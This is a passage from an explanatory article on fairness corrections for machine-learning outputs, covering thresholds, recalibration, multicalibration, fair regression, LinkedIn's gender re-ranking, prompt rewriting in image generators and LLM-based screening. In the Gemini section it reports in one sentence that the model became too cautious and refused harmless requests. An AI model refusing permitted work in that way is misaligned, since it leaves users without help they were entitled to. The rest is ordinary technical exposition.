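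In one hypothetical case, a hospital uses a system that predicts lung cancer but misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital first marks more Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. It continues until the false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it only by marking some white patients as low risk, which causes the system to miss more of their cancers without benefiting any Black patient.

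When the lender approves everyone in B with a score of 40%, B's true positive rate rises from 50% to 74%, while A's stays at 80%. Total errors rise from 200 to 212. To satisfy equal opportunity exactly, the lender then refuses 30 people in A, 18 of whom would have repaid. This raises total errors to 218 without giving anyone in B an extra loan.

Accuracy gives developers a reason to take the second step early. Changing decisions on borderline cases reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such cases. Lowering A's approval rate a little and raising B's a little therefore loses less accuracy than raising B's all the way, which would mean approving people who will probably default. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two fairness toolkits, using an in-training constraint on census data and reweighting on German credit data. In both cases, the gap narrowed because one group's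 rate rose and the other's fell. This does not prove that the fall was unnecessary. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite research on computer vision in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate for every group.

Lowering one group's rate can help another group or be pointless, depending on what the organisation is distributing. If a college has 500 places, a place that one applicant loses goes to another, so admitting fewer people from one group lets it admit more from the other. A hospital that stops investigating white patients' symptoms does not find more cancers in Black patients unless it gives them the freed appointments. The lender could be in either position, depending on whether its budget is fixed.

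Hardt and colleagues offer a different defence of equalized odds. If a group's score is uninformative, the constraint makes the lender's decisions worse for everyone, which gives the lender a reason to pay for better data on that group. Without the constraint, better data on a small group might never be worth the expense. But this defence depends on what the lender does later, and until then A's repayers bear much of the harm.

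Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum-rate constraints, which require every group to reach a set rate without lowering the rate for groups already above it. With a minimum true positive rate of 60%, the lender would approve 25 of the 60 people in B with a score of 40%, of whom 10 would repay and 15 would default. Errors would rise only to 205, and no one in A would lose a loan. A 20-point gap would remain, so someone who regards unequal treatment as wrong in itself will not accept this as a full solution.

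The lender also has to justify choosing 60%. A minimum can be expensive if the model is weak. If the lender has only the model's yes-or-no decisions, reaching 60% would mean approving 64 people in B, of whom 54 would default. This would be bad for the lender and for many of those borrowers.

### Lotteries and who loses

Two applicants in A with the same score, and even identical records, can get different decisions because of a random draw. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) points out that the equalized-odds algorithm sets only the probabilities of changing a decision and selects the people at random. A refused applicant who asked why would be told that the lender needed to refuse a certain share of people like them.

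If the lender ran the yes-or-no correction twice on the same borrowers, it would refuse about 106 of A's 300 approved applicants each time, but about 69 of the 106 refused in the first run would get a loan in the second. The expected error rates are the same for both runs. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) ran into a version of this problem with ThresholdOptimizer, the threshold method in the Fairlearn toolkit. Otherwise identical runs gave different results until Narla fixed the random seed, the number that determines the draws. Fixing the seed makes the outcome repeatable, but the reason for an applicant's refusal is still a random draw.

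The choice of method also affects who is refused. Achieving equalized odds with the lender's scores requires a true positive rate of 74% and a false positive rate of 22% in group A. At least three corrections produce those rates. All three approve some people with a score of 20%, but they refuse different people.

| Whom the lender refuses | Number refused | Number approved with a 20% score |
|---|---|---|
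| A random selection of all approved applicants | 26 | 14 |
| Only people with a 60% score | 39 | 27 |
| Only people with a 90% score | 22 | 10 |

The last option changes the fewest decisions, but it refuses the applicants most likely to repay. An auditor who saw only the groups' error rates could not tell the three options apart.

Minimising the number of changes isn't a safe way to choose between corrections. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) note that many classifiers can reach the same error rates, and they use the expected number of changed decisions to choose between them. They start from group thresholds and add random changes. This brought the groups to within roughly 5 to 7 points of each other on approval rates, both error rates and the reliability of approvals. The random changes affected about 6% of people in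 the COMPAS data and 3% in US census data. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on COMPAS and from 79% to 69% on the census data. They did not measure how much the set of people affected would differ under another correction with the same rates.

Mittelstadt and colleagues cite work by Michael Lohaus and others in which several methods of enforcing demographic parity made statistically indistinguishable decisions about individuals. This makes sense if all the methods use similar scores and try to stay accurate, because each will then change the same borderline cases. Methods are more likely to disagree when the fairness condition requires a lottery, or when two models with similar error rates rank people differently.

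The lender can avoid lotteries by choosing a condition that fixed thresholds can satisfy, such as equal opportunity or a minimum rate, or by accepting equalized odds only approximately. For example, if it approved everyone in B with a score of 40% and changed nothing for A, the true positive rates would be 80% and 74%, and the false positive rates 20% and 22%. The groups' rates would then differ by at most 6 points, with no random draws and only 212 errors.

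Better data can reduce the need for correction. Hardt and colleagues advise developers to use their algorithm only when they can no longer improve the features or collect more data. A more informative score for group B would raise the best rates that both groups can share.

Developers also need to understand the data, because the algorithm cannot detect why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations with exactly the same relationship between score, group and outcome. In one, the score uses a proxy with no direct bearing on repayment, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the other, it uses wealth, which differs between groups and directly affects repayment. The algorithm would make the same correction in both, but someone who knew what the features meant might remove profession and keep wealth.

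### Narla's test of ThresholdOptimizer

In September 2026, Narla published a test of ThresholdOptimizer on data about criminal justice, income, law students, consumer loans, agricultural loans, health care and school results. The study used up to three types of model in each of eight evaluations, for a total of 21 cases. In each case, it measured the gap between the highest and lowest group rates of positive predictions, before and after the tool applied demographic parity.

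The gap narrowed in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been larger than 20 points, and widened in 3 of the 4 where it had been smaller than 5. It narrowed in two of the three cases in between. The best results came from the law student data, where the gap fell from about 34 points to between 1 and 3. But two of the eight evaluations used those data. If they are counted only once, the gap narrowed in 6 of 11 or 7 of 12 cases where it had been larger than 20 points, depending on which evaluation is kept.

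Most of the failures in the large-gap cases came from very small groups. The COMPAS test data contained 1,235 people, but only seven were Asian and one was Native American. If a group has one member, its rate of positive predictions can only be 0% or 100%, so the gap between the highest and lowest group rates may depend entirely on that person. Narla recalculated the gaps using only groups with at least 30 people in the test data.

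Another failure arose because ThresholdOptimizer set thresholds using the same data that had trained the model. A random forest can almost memorise its training data, and on the school results it classified every training record correctly. Its scores for those students looked far more certain than its scores for new students, so the thresholds did not transfer. Narla repeated the test, holding out a quarter of the training data to choose thresholds.

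| Case where the gap widened | Original measurement | Repeated measurement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 to 71.4 points | 38.5 to 18.7 | Minimum group size |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 to 71.4 | 20.2 to 16.3 | Minimum group size |
| Census income, logistic regression | 30.1 to 34.8 | 30.1 to 11.4 | Minimum group size |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 30.2 to 37.3 | 30.2 to 7.8 | Minimum group size |
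| School results, random forest | 23.5 to 36.3 | 23.5 to 0.7 | Held-out thresholds |

With the minimum group size alone, the tool narrows the gap in 13 of 14 cases instead of 9, which is a much stronger result. If the tool were as likely to widen a gap as to narrow it, and the cases were independent, it would still narrow the gap in at least 9 of 14 cases about 21% of the time, but in at least 13 only about once in a thousand. However, the minimum leaves out people in the smallest groups, so the result can't show whether the tool helped or harmed them.

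Held-out thresholds were better for only some models. On the school and health data, Narla found that they helped the random forests but gave smaller improvements for logistic regression and gradient boosting.

The finding about small gaps is much weaker. A tool with no systematic effect would widen at least three of four gaps about 31% of the time. The four cases also come from only two datasets, one grouping borrowers by income and the other grouping businesses by legal type, so none concerns race or sex. The three gaps that widened grew by 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points, and all stayed below 4 points. A gap that starts near zero has little room to shrink, so random variation between training and test data will tend to increase it. Narla's advice to measure the gap before correcting it is still sensible, since a correction can reduce accuracy even if it barely changes the gap.

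Even the label "near-fair" depends on the measure. One of the four cases is a gradient boosting model that predicts which consumer loans will default. The gap in flag rates between income groups was only 2.4 percentage points, but the model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The ratio was large despite the small gap because the model flagged fewer than 4% of people overall. After the correction, the ratio was 0.97, close to parity, but the model reached it by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, twice the share who actually defaulted.

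Some of that increase may be due to the choice of accuracy measure rather than the fairness condition. ThresholdOptimizer was set to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters, a minority, as much total weight as everyone else, while the original model used a 50% threshold. Narla did not test thresholds chosen to maximise balanced accuracy without a fairness condition, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

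## Adjusting scores, rankings and generated outputs

A threshold turns a score into a yes or a no, but many systems leave that decision to someone else. They give a lender a probability, an employer a predicted salary, a recruiter a ranked list or a user a picture. Developers can also adjust these outputs without retraining the model.

### Recalibrating scores by group

If a score of 48% doesn't mean a 48% chance of repayment in every group, the developer can convert scores separately for each group. This takes a sample of people whose scores, groups and outcomes are known. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss and colleagues mention several standard conversions. Platt scaling replaces a model's output s with

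1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

and chooses a and b to fit the outcomes. Isotonic regression is more flexible and allows any curve that never falls as s rises.

The lender's branch model gave everyone at branch 1 a score of 48%, although half of A's borrowers there repaid and only a quarter of B's did. Recalibration by group changes the scores at both branches to 50% for A and 25% for B. The scores now match each group's recorded repayment rate, but the gap in average scores grows from 16 points back to the original 25. Recalibration can therefore widen the gap in approvals when recorded base rates differ.

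According to *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021), recalibration needs fresh, representative data, a small sample gives a weak guarantee, and a change in the population can require further correction. Splitting the sample by group weakens the guarantee further because each group has less data.

### Keeping calibration while equalizing one error rate

Because calibration and equalized odds generally conflict, Pleiss and colleagues asked whether a developer could keep calibration and equalize just one error rate. They measured errors on the score itself. The generalized false positive rate is the average score of people who default, and the generalized false negative rate is how far the average score of repayers falls short of 100%. For a calibrated score in a group with base rate p,

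false negative rate = (1 − p)/p × false positive rate

In the lender's calibrated scores, the false positive and false negative rates are both 30% in group A. In group B, the false positive rate is 19% and the false negative rate is three times that, 57%. Because the ratio of the two rates differs between groups, equalizing one rate across the groups makes the other unequal unless both rates are zero.

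To match one rate, the developer makes the scores of the better-served group less informative. The algorithm picks some of its members at random and gives them the group's base rate instead of their own score. Calibration survives, because a random selection from A really does repay 50% of the time. The share of people whose information the algorithm withholds is

α = (rate in the worse-served group − rate in the better-served group) / (rate if everyone got the base rate − rate in the better-served group)

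If better data cut B's false negative rate to 45%, the lender could raise A's rate to match by setting α = (45 − 30)/(50 − 30), or 75%. It would then give 450 of A's 600 borrowers a flat score of 50%, which would lower the average score of A's repayers from 70% to 55%. Nobody in B would benefit from this, and the gap in false positive rates would double from 15 points to 30.

Even this is impossible with the lender's actual scores. If the lender withheld information from everyone in A, A's false negative rate would be 50%, still below B's 57%.

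Pleiss and colleagues ran into the same obstacle when they tried to equalize false positive rates between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. On census income data, they equalized false negative rates between women and men, but the gap in false positive rates grew. On heart disease data, they weighted a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm. This was the only dataset where the adjustment did little harm, because the two age groups started out almost equal.

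They recommend their own algorithm only with reservations, because it equalizes the groups by making predictions worse for randomly chosen members of the better-served group. They also prove that no other method can keep calibration and equalize the chosen rate with fewer errors, unless someone finds a better model for the worse-served group. They usually advise choosing either calibration or the equal rate, or collecting better data. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* calibrates the score and equalizes only the errors of the decisions, but this still generally requires the lender to make less accurate decisions than it could.

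### Finding the groups that a score gets wrong

Recalibration by group helps only the groups that the developer thought to list. Suppose the lender's scores produce these totals:

| | Borrowers | Repayments predicted | Actual repayments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, group A | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Older, group A | 500 | 250 | 260 |
| Young, group B | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Older, group B | 300 | 80 | 70 |

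The average score is correct for A, B, young people and older people when each is checked separately, but it is wrong for every combination of group and age. Young members of B get scores 10 points too low.

Multiaccuracy requires the average error to be small in every group from a large, overlapping collection. If c(x) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and f(x) is the score, the condition is

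| E[ c(x) × (f(x) − y) ] | ≤ α, for every group in the collection

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a stricter condition, multicalibration, which also requires the average error to be small at each level of the score. Among young members of B who score 70%, for example, about 70% should have the predicted outcome, and the same should hold for everyone else with that score.

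Both conditions lead to a similar algorithm:

1. Calculate each person's error, the score minus the outcome, on a sample that did not train the model.
2. Search for a group whose errors point in the same direction. For multicalibration, search within bands of the score.
3. If the group's error, multiplied by its share of the population, exceeds α, shift the scores of its members to remove it.
4. Repeat until no group exceeds α.

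For young members of B, the product is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. With α = 0.005, the algorithm raises their scores by an average of 10 points. That leaves the score too high for young people as a whole and for B as a whole, so the search has to start again. Three more corrections, one for each remaining row, fix all the averages. In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), the algorithm saves its corrections as a list, and the system applies them in the same order to each new case.

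Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, tested such a loop on a network that classified faces as male or female. The search received a compressed description of each image, but not the person's sex or skin colour, and fitted a simple regression to the network's errors. After five rounds on 855 images, the overall error rate on 415 new images fell from 9.9% to 3.9%, and the rate for darker-skinned women fell from 39.8% to 12.5%. The rate for men rose from 0.4% to 1.8%, or from roughly one misclassified man to four.

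Kim and colleagues prove a loose "do-no-harm" guarantee, which allows a group's error rate to triple, plus a margin that the developer sets. They also retrained the last two layers of the network on the same images, which worked better than the loop and gave an error rate of 6.8% for darker-skinned women. But retraining requires access to the network, and it did worse than the loop when images were very scarce.

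The search can use only the information in its inputs. When Kim and colleagues replaced the compressed images with the network's internal features, the error rate for darker-skinned women was 13.6% or 17.0%, depending on the layer. A network trained to tell men from women may have discarded some of the information about skin colour that the search needed.

### When multicalibration adds anything

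A well-trained model may have few such errors left. Removing young B's 10-point error lowers the average squared error of all the lender's scores by 0.001, and ordinary training is already designed to make any reduction of that kind. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this idea into a theory of why large networks might become multicalibrated without any correction.

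Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset and measured the calibration error of the worst-off group. On four of the five tabular datasets, models that were already well calibrated, such as simple neural networks and logistic regression, improved little or not at all. On the fifth, which covers mortgage applications, the worst-off group's error fell by 3 to 7 points.

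| Model and data | Worst group's error, uncorrected | After the original multicalibration algorithm | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical visits | 8.6 points | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Naive Bayes, medical visits | 28.7 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Language model, toxic comments | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Image network trained on text, product reviews | 9.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 |

Naive Bayes, a simple method known for overconfident scores, improved greatly, but ordinary isotonic regression produced nearly the same improvement without using the groups. On images and text, the original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six tests.

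The correction also uses data that could have trained the model. On the medical data, the neural network's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.5%. About 17% of people in that dataset have the outcome, so a model that always predicted "no" would score about 83%. A newer algorithm in the same study kept accuracy at 86.4%, but its improvement in the worst group's error was within the margin of error.

Engineers at Meta report much better results. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes a list of features instead of a list of groups. Each round trains a set of decision trees on the features and the current score to correct the score's errors. The rounds stop when the corrections no longer help on held-out data. In live tests, 24 of 27 models performed significantly better with MCGrad than with Platt scaling, and Meta now uses MCGrad in hundreds of models.

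Tax and colleagues say these results contradict Hansen and colleagues' findings that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration can reduce accuracy. The two teams disagree less than this suggests, because MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by only 2.8% on the medical data, where Hansen and colleagues found no significant gain for good models. It reduced the error by 93% on employment records for 3.2 million people. The measure used for MCGrad compares a group's error with what chance would produce, so the same error gives a higher value in a larger dataset. Multicalibration seems most useful to organisations with a lot of data, such as Meta.

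Meta's live results also provide little evidence about fairness, because they cover accuracy and overall calibration but not errors for women or ethnic minorities. Tax and colleagues found that many engineers struggled to say which groups needed protection, so MCGrad doesn't require engineers to specify them. They warn that MCGrad could make predictions worse if the population changes.

Two papers suggest where the remaining gains are. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) finds that models trained on incomplete or indirect labels start with larger errors than models trained on clean labels, so there is more to correct. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the practical difficulty to dividing scores into bands in every round, and explores methods that avoid it.

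Multicalibrated scores can also be a better starting point for other corrections. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that a developer can later adjust these scores to meet fairness conditions on overlapping groups and still match the accuracy of the best fair model in a chosen family.

### Mapping numerical predictions to a common distribution

When a model predicts a quantity, such as a salary or a credit limit, demographic parity requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group, so that any cut-off applied later selects the same share of each group. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) divides the usual method into three steps. The developer estimates the distribution of predictions in each group, finds a common distribution close to all of them, and moves each group's predictions to it with as little change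 as possible, which is an optimal transport problem.

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, prove that the best solution has a simple formula. For a person in group g with prediction f,

new prediction = Σ_h p_h × Q_h(F_g(f))

where F_g(f) is the person's rank within their own group, Q_h gives the prediction at that rank in group h, and p_h is group h's share of the population. The disparate impact remover does something similar to features, though it uses the median across groups instead of an average weighted by their size.

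Suppose a model predicts these credit limits for the lender's borrowers, 60% of whom belong to A:

| Rank within group | Limit in A | Limit in B | New limit for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 10,000 | 6,000 | 8,400 |
| 90th percentile | 20,000 | 15,000 | 18,000 |

Suppose group A makes up 60% of borrowers and has a median credit limit of 10,000, while group B makes up 40% and has a median of 6,000. The adjustment gives both groups a median of 0.6 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 6,000 = 8,400, so the median borrower in A loses 1,600 and the median borrower in B gains 2,400. Applying the same weights at every rank keeps the average limit across all borrowers the same, because A's smaller changes affect more people. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group.

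The method needs predictions and groups but no outcomes, so the lender can fit it on applicants who haven't yet had a chance to repay. Chzhen and colleagues guarantee that the expected gap between two groups at the worst possible cut-off is at most 6/√(n + 1), where n is the size of the smaller group's sample. This limit is 6 percentage points for a sample of 10,000 and 30 for the lender's 400. The second is a weak guarantee, although the actual gap may be far smaller.

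A more serious drawback is that, if B's lower limits reflect lower incomes, some people in B will receive more credit than they can repay. The formula also uses each person's group, which the system can't always see. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) gives a method for that case. It estimates the group from the other features and chooses each prediction at random from a grid of values, with probabilities that equalize the distributions of predictions across groups.

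*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proves that, in a range of settings, adjusting predictions after training achieves the lowest worst-case error that any fair method could guarantee. A developer can therefore concentrate on making the predictions as accurate as possible before adjusting them.

### Re-ranking search results

A recruiter who searches for candidates may read only the first page of results, so the order matters as much as who is on the list. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe how LinkedIn adjusts that order by gender. If a group should make up a share p of the results, then among the first k candidates there must be

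at least p × k members of the group, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up

LinkedIn's algorithm fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate among the groups that haven't reached their maximum.

In a hypothetical search, 40% of the matching candidates are women. The four best men score 95, 93, 90 and 88, and the two best women score 85 and 82. Ranking by score alone puts the four men first. Under LinkedIn's rule, the first two places go to men. The third must go to a woman, because 40% of three is 1.2, which rounds down to one. The fourth goes to a man and the fifth to a woman. The man who scored 88 drops from fourth place to sixth.

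LinkedIn tested the algorithm for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw re-ranked results. The share of searches that met the minimum at every position rose from 33% to 95%. LinkedIn also measured skew, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a group's actual share to its target share. For the less represented gender in the first 100 results, average skew went from −0.259 to −0.011, which corresponds to a rise from about 77% of its target share to about 99%. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then extended the system to all its recruiters.

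The test shows that re-ranking changed what recruiters saw without measurably harming LinkedIn's business. It is unclear from the published results whether women received more messages or jobs. The fairness of the target also depends on the search, because LinkedIn sets the target to the gender balance among people who match the recruiter's criteria. Geyik and colleagues connect this to equal opportunity by treating everyone who matches as qualified. If women are less likely than men to list a skill they have, the search leaves out more qualified women before the re-ranking begins.

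The algorithm always meets its minimums with two or three groups but can fail with four or more, because several groups can become due for the same place. Another version by Geyik and colleagues rearranges earlier places when necessary and provably never fails. In simulations, this version put slightly weaker candidates near the top.

LinkedIn chose post-processing for two practical reasons. After its model has scored people, LinkedIn applies business rules, such as removing candidates who already work for the recruiter's company, and these rules could undo a correction made earlier. Post-processing also works with any model. Meta's system for housing advertisements similarly adjusts bids without changing the prediction model.

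### Rewriting prompts for image generators

An image generator given the prompt "a firefighter" may draw a man almost every time. The operator can leave the generator unchanged and add words such as "woman" or "South Asian" to some prompts before they reach it. OpenAI announced in July 2022 that DALL·E 2 now produced more varied people when a prompt did not specify race or gender.

An operator with a target can easily calculate how many prompts to change. If the generator draws women 5% of the time and always draws a woman when the prompt includes the word "woman", adding that word to 37% of prompts brings the share to 40%. Deciding which prompts to change is much harder. A user who asks for a Black firefighter has already specified the person's race, and a prompt about a historical event may imply the race or gender of the people in it.

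Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people on 22 February 2024, after users published pictures that included people of colour in Nazi-era German uniforms. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the next day that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google did not publish the exact mechanism, so rewritten prompts may have been only part of the cause.

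LinkedIn avoids this problem because each search returns a pool of real candidates, from which it can calculate a target. An image generator has no such pool. If a user asks for "a firefighter", the operator could aim for the makeup of today's fire service, of the whole population or of the user's country, and demographic parity does not specify which one to use. The target is clearer if the user asks for a German soldier in 1943, because the historical record largely determines it.

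### Language models in screening

Group fairness criteria are easy to apply when a language model scores or categorizes each applicant. An employer can compare selection rates or error rates by group, whatever kind of model produced them. It can correct those rates even if it only rents the model, as Xian and Zhao (2024) point out in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*.

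With more than two categories, one threshold per group is no longer enough. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derive the most accurate rule for a system that doesn't see anyone's group. For demographic parity, it chooses the category i with the highest value of

r_i(x) + Σ_g λ_ig × (1 − P(g | x) / P(g))

where r_i(x) is the probability that category i is correct, P(g | x) is the probability that this person belongs to group g, and P(g) is the group's share of all applicants. The algorithm sets the numbers λ to bring the groups' rates close enough together.

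Suppose a language model sorts job applicants into "interview", "hold" and "reject", and gives one applicant probabilities of 38%, 42% and 20%. Group B makes up 40% of applicants, and this applicant's record suggests an 80% chance of belonging to it. If λ is −0.05 for B and "interview" and zero elsewhere, the adjustment adds 5 points to "interview", raising it to 43% and changing the decision from "hold" to "interview". An applicant with only a 20% chance of belonging to B would lose 2.5 points on "interview" instead. The rule depends on good estimates of both the decision probabilities and the group probabilities, and a language model's stated confidence may need recalibration first.

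Telling a language model to be fair is a less dependable correction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked several models whether to interview job applicants. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a demand for only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Instructions against bias did not reliably remove the difference. Removing the patterns linked to race and gender from the models' internal activity reduced the difference to below 2.5%, but an employer who rents a model usually can't do that.

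Free text is harder to judge than scores or rankings, but some fairness criteria still apply to the facts in it. For example, if a language model summarises applicants for a hiring manager, the employer can check whether the summaries mention a required licence equally often for the women and men who hold it, which is a form of equal opportunity. The employer can also compare how often the summaries mention a gap in employment for women and for men.

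Tone and emphasis have no recorded outcome to compare with, so true and false positive rates can't be calculated for them. Calibration doesn't apply either, because it requires a probability. The employer could have another model rate each summary's warmth and compare the averages across groups, but equal averages would show only that the groups match on what that rating measures. Correcting a difference is also harder than moving a score, because the system can't average two paragraphs. It has to write a new one, and someone has to check that it is still true.

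## Compared with constraints imposed during training

Most fairness methods that researchers have studied change the training procedure. *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 341 methods, of which more than 200 worked during training and only 56 adjusted outputs afterwards. Researchers have widely assumed that output correction is the weaker approach because it is simple and leaves the model unchanged. Some theorems support that assumption and others contradict it, depending on the inputs available to the correction.

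### Three ways to constrain training

The simplest in-training method adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

average prediction error + λ × fairness violation

The violation could be the gap in approval rates, and a larger λ gives it more weight. But approval rates are hard to train on because a tiny change in a model's coefficients usually moves nobody across the threshold. The gap then stays the same, so it doesn't indicate which changes would reduce it. Developers therefore penalise a smoother measure. For example, MinDiff, a method in Google's TensorFlow software, penalises differences between the groups' score distributions. A smoother measure can improve while the decisions stay the same, as happened when the lender reweighted its data and included group as an input to the model.

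Alekh Agarwal and colleagues proposed a different method in 2018, in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. They set a limit on the gap and search for the most accurate classifier within it by training an ordinary classifier many times with changing weights. Suppose the lender wants demographic parity. It puts a price Λ on the gap, measured in errors, and minimises

errors + Λ × (approval rate in A − approval rate in B)

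One more approval in group A raises A's approval rate by 1/600 and so adds Λ/600 to the total. One more approval in group B subtracts Λ/400. With Λ = 120, these amounts are 0.2 and 0.3. Approving a repayer in B avoids one error and also subtracts 0.3 from the total, so that record gets a weight of 1.3. Approving a defaulter in B adds one error but subtracts 0.3, so that record gets a weight of 0.7.

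| | A, repaid | A, defaulted | B, repaid | B, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at Λ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights at Λ = 120 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Kamiran and Calders's weights | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The weights look much like those from reweighting. Kamiran and Calders calculate theirs once from the data, while Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm measures the gap in the classifier's decisions after each round and changes Λ accordingly.

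Suppose the classifier can reproduce the lender's calibrated scores. At Λ = 0, the gap in approval rates is 30 points. Once Λ passes 80, the classifier approves the 60 people in B with a score of 40%, and the gap falls to 15 points. Once Λ passes 120, it refuses the 100 people in A with a score of 60%, and B's approval rate becomes 1.7 points higher than A's. The algorithm then lowers Λ, and later rounds alternate between these last two classifiers. The final model picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each applicant. If it picks the classifier with the 15-point gap a tenth of the time, both groups have an approval rate of 35%, with 230 errors.

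Adversarial training uses a second model, the adversary, which tries to guess each person's group from the first model's output. The first model minimises

prediction error − α × adversary's error

so it gains when the adversary guesses badly. An adversary that saw only the lender's decisions could guess group with an average error of 35%, as in Feldman and colleagues' test. If the two approval rates were equal, it could do no better than 50%. For equalized odds, the adversary also sees whether each person repaid, so it can benefit only from differences between people with the same outcome. The two models train together, and each one's progress changes the other's task. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* warns that this can make training unstable.

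### When correcting outputs is optimal

Hardt, Price and Srebro proved that if a lender's score is Bayes-optimal, no classifier that satisfies equalized odds makes fewer errors than the best correction of that score, however the lender trains the classifier. A score is Bayes-optimal if it equals the true chance of repayment given everything the lender knows about a person, including their group.

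The proof works because people in the same group with the same true chance of repaying are interchangeable. If two members of B each have a 70% chance of repaying, approving either has the same expected effect on errors, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. One may have a high income and the other a long credit history, but using those details to tell them apart would not improve a fair classifier. If the score is only close to the true chance, the corrected decisions are still close to the best possible.

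Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, show how correction can fail badly. In their example, a person's group matches the outcome with probability 1 − ε, and a single yes-or-no feature matches it with probability 1 − 2ε. Let ε be 5% and call the feature a credit check. Among 2,000 applicants, half of whom would repay, the numbers are:

| Group | Credit check | Would repay | Would default | True chance of repayment |
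|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passed | 855 | 5 | 99.4% |
| A | Failed | 95 | 45 | 67.9% |
| B | Passed | 45 | 95 | 32.1% |
| B | Failed | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

A classifier trained only to make as few errors as possible approves everyone in A and refuses everyone in B. It is wrong about 100 people, or 5%, and ignores the credit check. The lender then adjusts the decisions to satisfy equalized odds, using only each person's group and the classifier's decision. Everyone in a group has the same decision, so the lender can only approve a random share of each group. Its true and false positive rates in a group both equal that share. Equalized odds requires the same share in A and B, and whatever share the lender picks, it is wrong about half of all applicants.

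A much better fair rule is to approve everyone who passes the credit check. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and the error rate is 2ε, or 10%.

The two results differ in what the lender has to correct. Hardt and colleagues assume that it has the true chances in the last column of the table. It could then approve exactly the people who passed the credit check by setting a threshold of 80% for A and 20% for B. The yes-or-no classifier is also optimal by its own standard, but its output doesn't distinguish a chance of 99.4% from one of 67.9%. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with hinge loss, the error measure behind support vector machines. If the model is free to take any form, it does not happen with squared error or other strictly convex measures, which reward a model for predicting the right probability.

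A restricted model can fail even with squared error. If the lender may use only one feature in a linear model, the best choice is group membership, and correcting the model's outputs again produces a constant prediction. Its squared error is 0.25, while a fair model using the credit check would have an error of at most 0.09. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, fairness has to be part of the learning process. Their example is extreme, though, since 95% of group A and 5% of group B would repay.

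Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove a more general result for equalized odds. If both approaches use the same error measure, the best fair classifier found during training is at least as accurate as the best one produced by correcting outputs afterward. Correction must treat two people alike if they share a group and an original output, while training has no such restriction. This is consistent with Hardt and colleagues' theorem, because the restriction doesn't reduce accuracy when the original output is the true probability of the outcome.

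Tang and Zhang's theorem compares the best possible classifiers, which an algorithm may not find. Woodworth and colleagues prove that learning the best fair yes-or-no classifier during training is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods use approximations. Imposing constraints during training also doesn't remove the need for randomized decisions, because Tang and Zhang show that a rule without randomness can satisfy equalized odds exactly only under restrictive conditions on the data.

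### Three routes to the same classifier

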